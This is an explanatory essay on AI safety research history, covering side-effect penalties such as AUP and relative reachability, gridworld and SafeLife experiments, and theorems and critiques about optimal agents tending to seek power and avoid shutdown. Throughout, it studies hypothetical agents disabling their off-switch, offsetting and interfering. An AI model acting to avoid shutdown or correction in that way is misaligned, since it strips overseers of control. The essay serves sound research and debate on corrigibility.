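Relative reachability also penalizes the sideways push less than the push into the corner. Suppose the room allows 100 arrangements of robot and crate, all reachable if the robot waits, and that 90 are still reachable after the sideways push and 20 after the push into the corner. If the measure ignores distance (γ = 1), the penalties are 0.1 and 0.8. An older, simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. On DeepMind's board it gave both pushes the maximum penalty, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of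 it and so never restores the exact arrangement. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with this older penalty pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline they chose.

### What to compare the world with

One of the boards that Krakovna and colleagues built shows why choosing a baseline is difficult. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the penalty compared the present state with the starting state, eating the sushi counted as a change, so agents trained with relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt to prevent it. The researchers call this behavior interference.

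On another board, the belt is about to drop a vase, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The penalty might compare the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent keeps losing points while the vase is intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is known as offsetting.

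Turner's group avoided both by asking, at every step, what would happen if the agent did nothing *now*. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this stepwise baseline in a later revision of their paper and credited Turner's group for it. They also found that it can still miss damage. Doing nothing in a moving car on a winding road leads to a crash that would ruin the car anyway, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside.

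Penalising gains as well as losses matters for corrigibility. Suppose an agent expects its overseers to switch it off unless it acts. It can achieve nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch leaves it far more capable than doing nothing would. A measure that counts only losses does not discourage the agent from disabling the switch, whereas AUP penalises this heavily.

However, AUP does this only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an auxiliary goal that awards 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent has two steps to disable the switch, it can do nothing on the first and disable it on the second, which is worth 249. Comparing disabling the switch immediately with doing nothing for one step therefore gives a penalty of 1, when the real difference between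 staying on and shutting down is about 250. The remedy was to let the agent use a model of the world to predict the result of several steps of inaction.

### Five boards, seven agents

Turner and colleagues compared the measures on five boards. *Options* is a version of DeepMind's box problem. In *Damage* the agent must not bump into a person pacing back and forth. In *Correction*, which they designed, it must let itself be shut down even though this prevents it from reaching the goal. *Offset* is the vase problem. In *Interference* it must let a moving pallet reach a person.

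| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a world model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a world model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
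| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The table does not show a clear win for Oregon State over DeepMind. The version of relative reachability tested counted only losses and used the never-acted baseline, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five boards if it borrowed their design choices. They also noted DeepMind's finding that a version without discounting avoids offsetting. The agent that passed all five boards had a perfect model of its board and planned nine steps ahead, which no robot in a real factory could do. Still, the comparison shows which design choice causes which failure, and this would have been harder to see in a larger, messier environment.

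Krakovna and colleagues then tested the off-switch problem on the board Turner's group had designed. With the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for changes in either direction left it alone. This held for both relative reachability and AUP, so DeepMind's results confirmed the university group's reasoning about gains. Krakovna and colleagues also noted that penalising gains can stop an agent from making improvements people want.

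More surprisingly, Turner and colleagues needed only a few auxiliary goals, which they generated at random by giving each state of the board an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1. They normally used 30, but five were enough on *Options*. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals to find one that happened to protect the crate. This result suggests that wedging a crate in a corner makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve.

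None of this needed much computing. Each training run had 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, and the program updated 31 tables of numbers after each step. That comes to fewer than four million table entries updated per run, which an ordinary laptop can handle. DeepMind's experiments used the same kind of table-based learning, with 10,000 episodes per run, 20 repetitions and eight settings of β for each penalty and board. Krakovna and colleagues called their boards simplistic but defended them as a proof of concept, arguing that good and bad behaviour would be harder to isolate in anything more complex.

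### Scaling AUP up to SafeLife

In December 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley published *SafeLife 1.0*, which gave researchers a harder test. They wrote that relative reachability and AUP both needed more work before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and its presence alone can upset a nearby pattern. SafeLife has billions of states, where the earlier grids had dozens, and a small disturbance can spread for many steps.

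Six months later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, all at Oregon State University, took up the challenge in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted. They dropped the SCALE term and averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals. They also had to replace the random goals, because an agent in such a large world would need far too much experience to learn how well it could pursue them.

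They instead used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random and collected images of the board. The autoencoder learned to compress each image to a single number, and the agent's one auxiliary goal was to make that number as large as possible, whatever it represented. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could pursue this goal. In the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

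In the *append* tasks, the agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas, and in the *prune* tasks it earns reward for removing red cells. It earns nothing for green cells, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from the pattern they would have formed without the agent. The comparison included Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm with no penalty, and a simple penalty for any change from the starting state.

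| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Simple change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | Similar | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-still | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn | 111% | 39% | Usually earned nothing |

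AUP did best where the world changed by itself. In append-spawn, fixed sources keep producing yellow cells at random, and a simple penalty on every change left the agent wandering aimlessly. On the three boards without such sources, that penalty protected green cells well, though the agent got less done. The append-spawn result matters most for the argument, because real environments also change on their own.

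The results depend heavily on which boards the agent gets. Turner and colleagues generated eight boards at a time, trained the agent on them and scored it on the same eight. In a separate search over settings on append-still-easy, standard AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward but caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment on the same task. Side effects tended to increase as the agent trained on more boards, although AUP caused fewer than PPO at every number of boards they tried.

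In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary goals led to fewer side effects. In SafeLife, a larger environment, one goal worked well, while four or eight worked worse. Someone who had tested only gridworlds would therefore have wrongly advised practitioners to use more goals. The researchers suspected that the ability to achieve one goal rises and falls with the ability to achieve most others, which would explain why a single goal can be enough, but they could not explain why adding more made the results worse.

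The four SafeLife tasks also had no off-switch, unlike the *Correction* gridworld, so they tested whether AUP limits damage in a complicated world but not whether it makes an agent accept shutdown. With better equipment, Turner's group learned more about side effects but added nothing to the evidence on corrigibility from *Correction*.

### What more compute could have added

More compute would have made little difference to the formulas. A person can find the flaws of offsetting and interference by thinking about a vase on a conveyor belt, and can confirm them with a tiny simulation. On the five boards, each agent either passed or failed once the settings were reasonable, so repeating the tests thousands of times on a cluster would not have changed the table much.

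Even DeepMind's computers could not have calculated relative reachability exactly in a large world, because the exact measure needs the distance between every pair of states. A five-by-five board with one box has 600 states and an easily manageable 360,000 pairs, but a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the exact measure was not tractable beyond gridworlds, and suggested computing it over a representative sample of states instead. They needed a better approximation before more hardware could help. AUP scales more easily because it requires learning only one set of values for each auxiliary goal.

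In SafeLife, compute begins to look like a real constraint. The experiments ran on NVIDIA 2080 Ti cards, which gamers also buy, and V100s, which are built for data centres. Turner and colleagues report that one run on one graphics processor took 6 hours for PPO, 8 for AUP and 16 for DQN, another standard algorithm. With 18 runs for most methods on each of four tasks, the main comparison comes to roughly 2,900 hours. The search over settings probably took another 3,000. Together that is about eight months on one card, or a month on eight, assuming that all the tasks took equally long.

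Assuming for illustration that rented processors cost $1 an hour, the experiments would have cost about $6,000, a fifth of Turner's $30,000 grant. A researcher living on such a grant could have paid for one task and one set of runs, but the whole project would have strained their budget. Turner presumably didn't have to choose between the two, since his co-authors had support from the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and a university department usually has some graphics cards.

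With a bigger budget, the group could have trained on more than four sets of boards per task, which would have helped because results varied so much between sets. They could also have tuned each method for each task instead of only on append-still-easy. They left SafeLife's harder navigation tasks for later. Random auxiliary goals might also have become feasible, though the autoencoder needed less computing and was perhaps more interesting. These changes would have strengthened the evidence, but they seem unlikely to have changed the direction of the research.

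The part of the explanation about engineers holds up somewhat better. The gridworld paper needed a table-learning program and five small boards. The SafeLife paper needed an autoencoder, several networks trained in sequence and many runs to supervise, and it credits Turner and Neale Ratzlaff as equal contributors. Someone working alone might have found a collaborator harder to get than the graphics cards.

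### Did outsiders just copy DeepMind?

DeepMind's researchers had ample compute and still chose gridworlds, which is evidence that a lack of compute was not the only reason people worked on toy models. Someone who favours the compute explanation might answer that DeepMind had its own reasons for using gridworlds, and that outsiders then copied the format because it needed little compute and a rich laboratory had made it respectable.

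Turner took the crate problem from Leike's set of gridworlds and the vase problem from Krakovna's work. DeepMind had published the code for Leike's gridworlds, so anyone could start an experiment without building an environment first. The format spread widely, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists AI Safety Gridworlds first among its test environments. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes earlier work on side effects by Krakovna's and Turner's groups as generally limited to simple gridworlds.

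But the format was older than DeepMind's set. Burns and Tang (2022), in *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition*, call gridworlds "long-utilised" in AI research, particularly in reinforcement learning. Outsiders also helped make DeepMind's boards. Max Harms and others at MIRI worked with Leike's group on the absent-supervisor board, and Toby Ord suggested the idea behind the tomato plants. Two of the five problems in Turner's comparison came from another group, Gavin Leech and three colleagues, and Krakovna took a baseline and an off-switch test from Turner. Because the influence ran in both directions, this looks more like a shared research community than poor researchers copying a rich lab.

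Turner's next project is even harder to explain as copying DeepMind. He published the gridworld comparison in February 2019 and the SafeLife results in June 2020. His group had fewer resources than DeepMind but ran the larger test, and believed that AUP was the first general method to reduce side effects in a complex environment while still performing well on the task. If he had used small boards only because DeepMind had approved them, he would probably have waited for DeepMind to scale up first. By June 2020, OpenAI had also released Safety Gym, a respectable alternative to gridworlds in which simulated robots learn to avoid hazards in a world with physics, although it was not designed to test side effects.

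A weaker version of the reply is still plausible, because DeepMind's total computing capacity doesn't show how much of it a safety researcher could use. Leike's group might have had to compete with other teams for the capacity to run a larger project. But the group gave good scientific reasons for its small boards, and DeepMind could probably have spared enough capacity for a modest experiment in its own three-dimensional environment.

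Researchers also kept using the boards after capable models became available. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them to language models as text, giving the model the grid and its available moves but no description of the goal or the danger. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* also tests language models on five of the boards, alongside office tasks such as moving a database. Researchers who can query a capable model evidently still value a board on which they know exactly what the safe behaviour is. Later work builds on AUP as well. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces its Q-values with other kinds of score and adjusts λ while the system runs.

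Turner and Krakovna both seem to have moved on from impact measures. Turner reprinted both AUP papers in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but the same year, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called the method pointless for aligning advanced AI. A commenter on that essay agreed that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and had also moved on from the topic. The commenter was probably Krakovna, having worked on impact measures and often recommended Turner's later work to researchers at "DM", evidently DeepMind. The problem the commenter described was limited usefulness rather than limited equipment. If the commenter was Krakovna, a researcher at a laboratory with far more compute than Oregon State had reached much the same verdict as Turner.

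## The power-seeking theorems

The gridworld tests of AUP had suggested that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Turner next set out to prove something general about such patterns. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common when nobody knows the reward function. They first posted the paper in December 2019, and NeurIPS accepted a later version in 2021.

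Critics of Bostrom's argument, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thought the fear of power-seeking projected human instincts onto machines. In the paper, Turner and colleagues looked for a version of Bostrom's claim that assumed nothing about instincts and depended only on the structure of an MDP.

### POWER in a five-state building

Turner and colleagues start from a view of power common in philosophy, that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a goal is a reward function, so they average over many reward functions how well an agent could do from a given state:

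POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution. V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R would collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change what it earns there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

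Suppose a robot stands in a doorway and has two actions. One shuts it down permanently, which puts it in the state *off*. The other takes it into a *hall*, where it can stay indefinitely or move on to a *workshop* or a *garage*, neither of which it can leave. Entering the hall therefore lets it end up in any of three states. Let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

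From *off*, the robot collects R(off) at every step. The subtraction and scaling leave only R(off), which averages 1/2. From the hall, the best plan is to pick whichever of the three places has the highest reward and stay there. The highest of n such random numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the hall's POWER is 3/4.

Suppose one draw gives rewards of 0.6 for *off*, 0.2 for the hall, 0.9 for the workshop and 0.5 for the garage, with γ = 0.9. From the hall, the robot goes to the workshop and earns a discounted total of 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 after the current step. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, the workshop's reward. The same calculation for *off* gives 0.6. A state's POWER is the average of this result over all draws.

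The paper defines one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Entering the hall therefore seeks more POWER than shutting down. But this result depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gave 1 point for being off and nothing for anything else, *off* would have the most POWER of any state. The symmetry argument gives Turner and colleagues a result that doesn't depend on choosing one particular distribution.

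### Swapping the rewards

Any reward function that makes shutting down strictly the best choice at the doorway must give *Off* a higher reward than the hall, because the robot could instead stay in the hall forever, just as it can stay off forever.

Swapping the rewards for staying in the hall and being off, while leaving the others unchanged, makes entering the hall strictly better than shutting down.

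Swapping the rewards a second time restores the original function, so no two reward functions share the same swapped version. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours the hall. Some functions may favour the hall both before and after the swap, because of the workshop or the garage, but none can favour shutdown both times, so the functions that favour shutdown can never be the majority.

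For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four states after the doorway.

| Discount factor γ | Arrangements where shutdown is best | Arrangements where the hall is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 14 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 |

A patient robot shuts down only if *off* has the 10. With γ = 0.3, a robot that could earn 10 in the workshop may still prefer 5 for being off, because it would first have to spend a step in a hall worth 2 or 0. With γ = 0, it compares only the next state's reward, so as many reward assignments favor the hall as favor shutting down. The symmetry argument guarantees that at least as many assignments favor the hall, but the size of the difference depends on how far ahead the robot looks.

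### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They call one action optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. This definition allows ties. To guarantee that at least one orbit is not tied, the better-connected action must also offer an extra option, such as the workshop, that is uniquely best for some reward function.

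"Most" here is a count that weights every rearrangement equally, not the probability that engineers will end up with a particular reward function. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

The theorems also require that the environment have finitely many states and actions, that the agent be able to see which state it is in, and that its policy be optimal. For the result that holds at every discount factor, the futures available after one action must include a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other, with the same timing. The agent must also have no other way into either set of futures. The hall meets these conditions because the robot can stop there immediately. If it had to go on to the workshop or the garage, every outcome would come one step later than shutdown, and the timing would no longer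 match.

When an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, the timing of rewards does not matter. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies for such agents tend not to settle in any one state when they could settle in others. An MDP usually represents shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave, so these policies tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, an immediate death leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding a ghost, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

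### Agents that are not optimal

No realistic training method produces optimal policies in a large environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the counting argument also holds without optimality, as long as changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, a property they call retargetability. The settings can be a utility function, a reward signal used in training or just a number.

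A simplified version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: a ghost kills him, he reaches an apple, or he reaches a cherry. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that maximises utility chooses the ghost in two of them and a fruit in the other four. An agent that picks an outcome at random gets a fruit two times in three. A third agent has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only at 1, so five of its six settings lead to a fruit. Only the first agent optimises anything, yet under most settings all three are more likely to survive than to die. An agent that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

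The general theorem uses n different swaps instead of one. Suppose that for each setting that leads the agent to prefer outcomes in set A, n permitted rearrangements of that setting lead it to prefer outcomes in set B, and that these never overlap with the rearrangements of another such setting. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

Retargetability produces a tendency to survive only when changing an agent's settings redirects it among long-term outcomes, since survival keeps more of those available. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five possible moves, and suppose that only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. If the agent's settings instead attach rewards to the moves themselves, it will choose one of the four fatal moves for most settings.

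Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether agents will leave the game's first room. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player has left, so an agent that maximises reward for the final screen will usually leave. Whether a trained agent leaves depends on the learning algorithm. DQN explores too poorly to get out of the room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the rewards can redirect it to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will train agents that seek power in the real world. They reached these conclusions by proof and informal argument, without training an agent.

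### What the proofs took

The first paper appeared at NeurIPS 2021, almost two years after it was first posted. Turner had no group of engineers, but he had a lot of help. He worked with four co-authors, at Oregon State, Mississippi State and Berkeley, and they thank 29 people by name for feedback, including Krakovna, Kosoy, Hubinger and Gleave. The LTFF and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, helped to fund Turner's work, and CHAI supported him and two of his co-authors. By his own later count, he proved 281 theorems for his dissertation.

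The work needed little computing. The project included a program that calculates POWER exactly in small deterministic MDPs, which is useful for checking examples. The bottleneck in the second paper was the mathematics. Turner and Tadepalli needed several pages of proof for their claims about a single video game, and hoped that further lemmas would shorten such arguments.

More compute could not have replaced the proofs. Finding an optimal policy for even one reward function in a large environment is hard, and there are uncountably many reward functions. A laboratory that trained 10,000 agents would have learned only about those agents and the one or few methods used to train them. The theorems cover every reward function in any environment that meets their conditions, and the 2022 version also covers decision procedures that nobody has built.

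An experiment in 2021 might also have found no resistance to shutdown because the agents were not capable enough to resist. Turner and Tadepalli argue that the reinforcement learning agents of the time were safe only because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. If so, researchers would have learned little about the agents' incentives from such a result. This supports the explanation that researchers had no suitable model to study, at least for this question.

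But a researcher could have tested how closely trained agents follow the count by training several hundred agents in a gridworld, each with a different rearrangement of the rewards, and recording how many avoided the off state. That would have needed much less equipment than the SafeLife experiments. Turner seems to have chosen proofs over such a test less because of his budget than because he judged the proofs more valuable.

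### Faults visible on paper

Turner and colleagues found one limitation themselves. They built a small environment where the best action usually isn't the one that gives the agent more POWER, though it seems almost true by definition that it would be. One state has POWER 3/4 and another has 2/3, yet moving to the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. From the first state, the agent can eventually reach every ending available from the second, plus one more, but for most reward functions that route is a detour. POWER is an average, so a minority of reward functions that benefit greatly from the extra ending can raise it. Turner kept the counterexample in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

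POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. By this measure, anyone standing in front of a rack of lottery tickets has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER based on the policies an agent actually knows. In their example, the agent can reach five final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the starting state's POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has found three of the final states, and 5/6 for one that knows all five.

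The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes what people infer from them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The argument for existential risk needs the strongest claim, that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. As in his criticism of Bostrom, Thorstad relies on agents having several goals at once. For example, money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

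The theorems do leave this gap. In the building example, they show that the robot tends to enter the hall, but the example contains no people for it to harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they call this an extrapolation. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes it away from others. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't imply human extinction without a further argument. They could still matter for corrigibility, where an agent that resists being switched off is already a problem, whatever else it does.

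Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also a solo paper, makes a more basic objection to the counting: the number of rearrangements of an agent's values that lead to some behaviour may be no evidence of how the agent is likely to turn out. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, far more rearrangements favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. The same may be true of an AI system that learns its values from reasonably well-chosen training.

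Thorstad also describes a possible fix, which he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large, inescapable network of harmless states. In the building example, suppose *off* becomes 100 connected states and the robot can stay in any of them. The POWER of *off* rises from 1/2 to 100/101, well above the hall's 3/4, and the same theorems now imply that most reward functions favour shutdown.

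If agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy solution. If agents would instead see that its states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown is much weaker. A defender could merge any states that no plausible agent would distinguish, so that Dreamland counts once. But someone has to decide which differences an agent cares about, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to require no such knowledge. This looks like the most damaging of Thorstad's objections, and anyone could have made it in 2019 with pencil and paper.

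Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve the correct part of the idea with fewer assumptions. He notes that the earlier theorems depend on particular kinds of goal or environment, such as discounted rewards that add up over time. He instead uses finite decision trees, where an agent assigns a utility to each final outcome and maximises expected utility. He represents ignorance of the agent's goals with a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, rules none out, and almost never assigns all outcomes the same utility.

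In Tarsney's framework, a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. He defines "wider" in three ways and shows what each implies.

| One position's lotteries, compared with another's | What follows for a random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| Include all of the other's, and more | It is more likely to choose the wider position, but not certain to |
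| Extend beyond the other's in every direction | It chooses the wider position with probability 1 |
| Include a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the wider position |

The original robot meets only the relabelling condition, because it can never be off once it has entered the hall. If the hall had its own off-switch, the robot could enter and still shut down later, so it would lose no options by entering and the stronger guarantee of simple inclusion would apply. Tarsney makes much the same argument for survival in general, since an agent that stays alive can usually produce the same result as its death by doing nothing. He also shows that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position where its options are wider in every direction.

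These results don't depend on discounting or on counting rearrangements of a particular reward function, but they often fail to apply. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither option is wider, and Tarsney proves that no notion of power that works this way can rank every pair of options. He expects the idea to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. He doesn't claim to have re-established the whole case for catastrophe, and is unsure how much weight that case deserves.

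### Faults that trained systems could expose

Other weaknesses depend on what training does to a neural network. The best known is that a network need not pursue the reward used to train it. Reward adjusts the network's parameters, and the resulting system may pursue a different goal or have no single goal. Turner made this argument himself in 2022, and he later came close to wanting to retract *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* because he feared it misled people about trained agents.

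The retargetability paper partly avoids the problem because it can treat reward as a setting of the training process, which the system does not need to have as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies if changing the reward during training would redirect the finished system's behaviour in the right way. Whether real training has this property is an empirical question, and their main argument that it does is an analogy with changing a person's reward circuitry.

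Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take a different approach to the gap. Training shows how an agent acts in the situations it meets, but many goals would produce the same actions there. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents learned on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so their behavior fit both the goal of collecting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end.

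Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They assume the agent learns a random goal from this set and then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. During training, the agent never visited the shutdown state or the other states it can now reach, so swapping the rewards of these states doesn't change its behaviour in training. Each goal with swapped rewards is therefore still in the set, and the symmetry argument applies again.

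Each swap exchanges the shutdown reward with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so the other state is more valuable if its discounted visits add up to more than one. With γ = 0.9, a room that the agent reaches on the tenth step and never leaves counts for about 3.9 visits. If n states pass this test, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. This share is at least three quarters with three such states and at least 99% with 99.

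This answers part of the complaint that the theorems ignore how designers train agents, since Krakovna and Kramar count only goals consistent with the training. But the proof assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. A network might be much more likely to learn simple goals, or goals related to what it has already learned. The proof also assumes that the new situation is completely cut off from the old ones, so it doesn't cover a developer who regularly shuts the agent down during training and rewards it for complying. Krakovna and Kramar list most of these assumptions and ask others to relax them or investigate how likely they are to hold.

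Both of them worked at DeepMind and published this extension in April 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. They had access to some of the best computing equipment in the world and still wrote a short paper with proofs and no experiments of their own. As with DeepMind's gridworlds, a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain that choice.

Large language models also give reason to doubt the assumption that an agent knows nothing about human values. Thorstad argues that arguments for catastrophe often give an AI system enough intelligence to defeat humanity but too little to understand why it shouldn't. He calls this the "wise fool" problem. In his later paper, he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible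 moral reasons.

One conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, since a model can describe good behaviour without being disposed to behave that way. Still, nobody could have learned much from asking GPT-2 the same question in 2019. Researchers needed a capable model to find out how much moral understanding comes from training on human text, and they need experiments on behaviour, including the later tests of shutdown in language models, to find out whether that understanding affects what a model does.

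### A formal paper as an argument

The theorems may have influenced researchers most by making an old idea respectable. A commenter on Turner's 2022 retrospective, probably Krakovna, reported often pointing researchers at DeepMind, especially those in reinforcement learning, to the power-seeking paper to explain why agents with different goals might want the same things. The commenter considered a formal NeurIPS paper a much better reference for that audience than *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro's informal 2008 essay making the same case. The commenter also described the work as useful for convincing machine learning researchers that alignment is hard.

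This is one person's account of recommending a paper, and it doesn't show how many readers changed their minds. But it suggests why theory was a sensible way to reach reinforcement learning researchers. They already used MDPs and could check a proof without sharing its author's worries about AI. In 2021, nobody could instead show them a convincing demonstration of a capable model resisting shutdown.

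The same strength made the paper easier to misuse. A reader may remember the title and forget that "most" refers to rearrangements of rewards, or that the theorems are about optimal policies. Turner and colleagues stated both limits and wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, but with such a memorable title, the result was always likely to be repeated without those limits.

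## Alex Turner's move from theorems to experiments

By October 2024, when Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the power-seeking paper, he had spent almost two years running experiments on trained networks. He wrote about his theoretical period in 2022 and again in 2024, and if a lack of compute had kept him on theory, he would probably have mentioned it there.

### Regrets in 2022

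Turner wrote *Looking back on my alignment PhD* as he was leaving Oregon State, a few months before he turned to experiments. Much of it is about his mistakes, such as staying with problems he found comfortable. In the summer of 2019 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. The idea made Turner uneasy, and he told himself he should read more papers first. He went back to well-defined problems because proving theorems felt good, whether or not they mattered for alignment. He concluded he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

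The commenter, probably Krakovna, asked Turner why, since a better understanding of power-seeking seemed useful. Turner imagined a future in which his theorems had been necessary to solve alignment, and said it didn't sound realistic. The commenter thought it might happen, because others could build on his formalism to design systems without incentives to seek power. They disagreed about the theory's value, and neither mentioned equipment.

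Turner also describes social pressures. He felt insecure about his credentials when he started, so he set out to become respected first. He worried about upvotes on LessWrong and about leaving himself open to criticism. He studied subjects such as analysis and topology partly because he felt indebted until he could match the thinkers he admired. Habryka had praised this kind of reading when he recommended the 2019 grant. A theorem suits someone with these worries because a hostile reader can question its relevance much more easily than its truth. Turner's account therefore supports the explanation based on readers and funders about as well as the one based on taste.

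Turner mentions one practical obstacle, an injury to his hands that stopped him typing. He describes how it affected his morale but doesn't connect it with his choice of method. Typing up hundreds of proofs can't have been much easier than programming.

### A forecast about robots

In 2024 Turner gave another reason, which the earlier essay doesn't mention. Between 2018 and 2021 he had expected the path to general AI to be longer and to run through real-world robotics and deep reinforcement learning. If he had been right, an agent on a small board would have been a reasonable toy model of the systems he feared, and studying text generators would have been a distraction.

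Turner found his old examples quaint in light of language models. He thought a robot built on one might break a vase through clumsiness, but he found it hard to imagine that it would understand a request to clean a room and still smash vases to finish sooner. This differs from Karnofsky's explanation that the available models were too weak to study, and Turner had been watching a different branch of the field.

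### Why he left theory

In early 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope decided that it was a mistake to reason about AI risk, as people usually did, by asking what an AI's single goal would be. Their alternative, shard theory, describes a trained network as a collection of influences on its decisions, each active in particular situations. They applied the same idea to people, who tend to care more about someone they can see. Turner spent most of 2022 on this work, which was still conceptual.

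Turner says he switched to empirical work at the end of that year because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete impact. He was also tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet isn't very productive. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and to explain his theory when they asked how he had done it.

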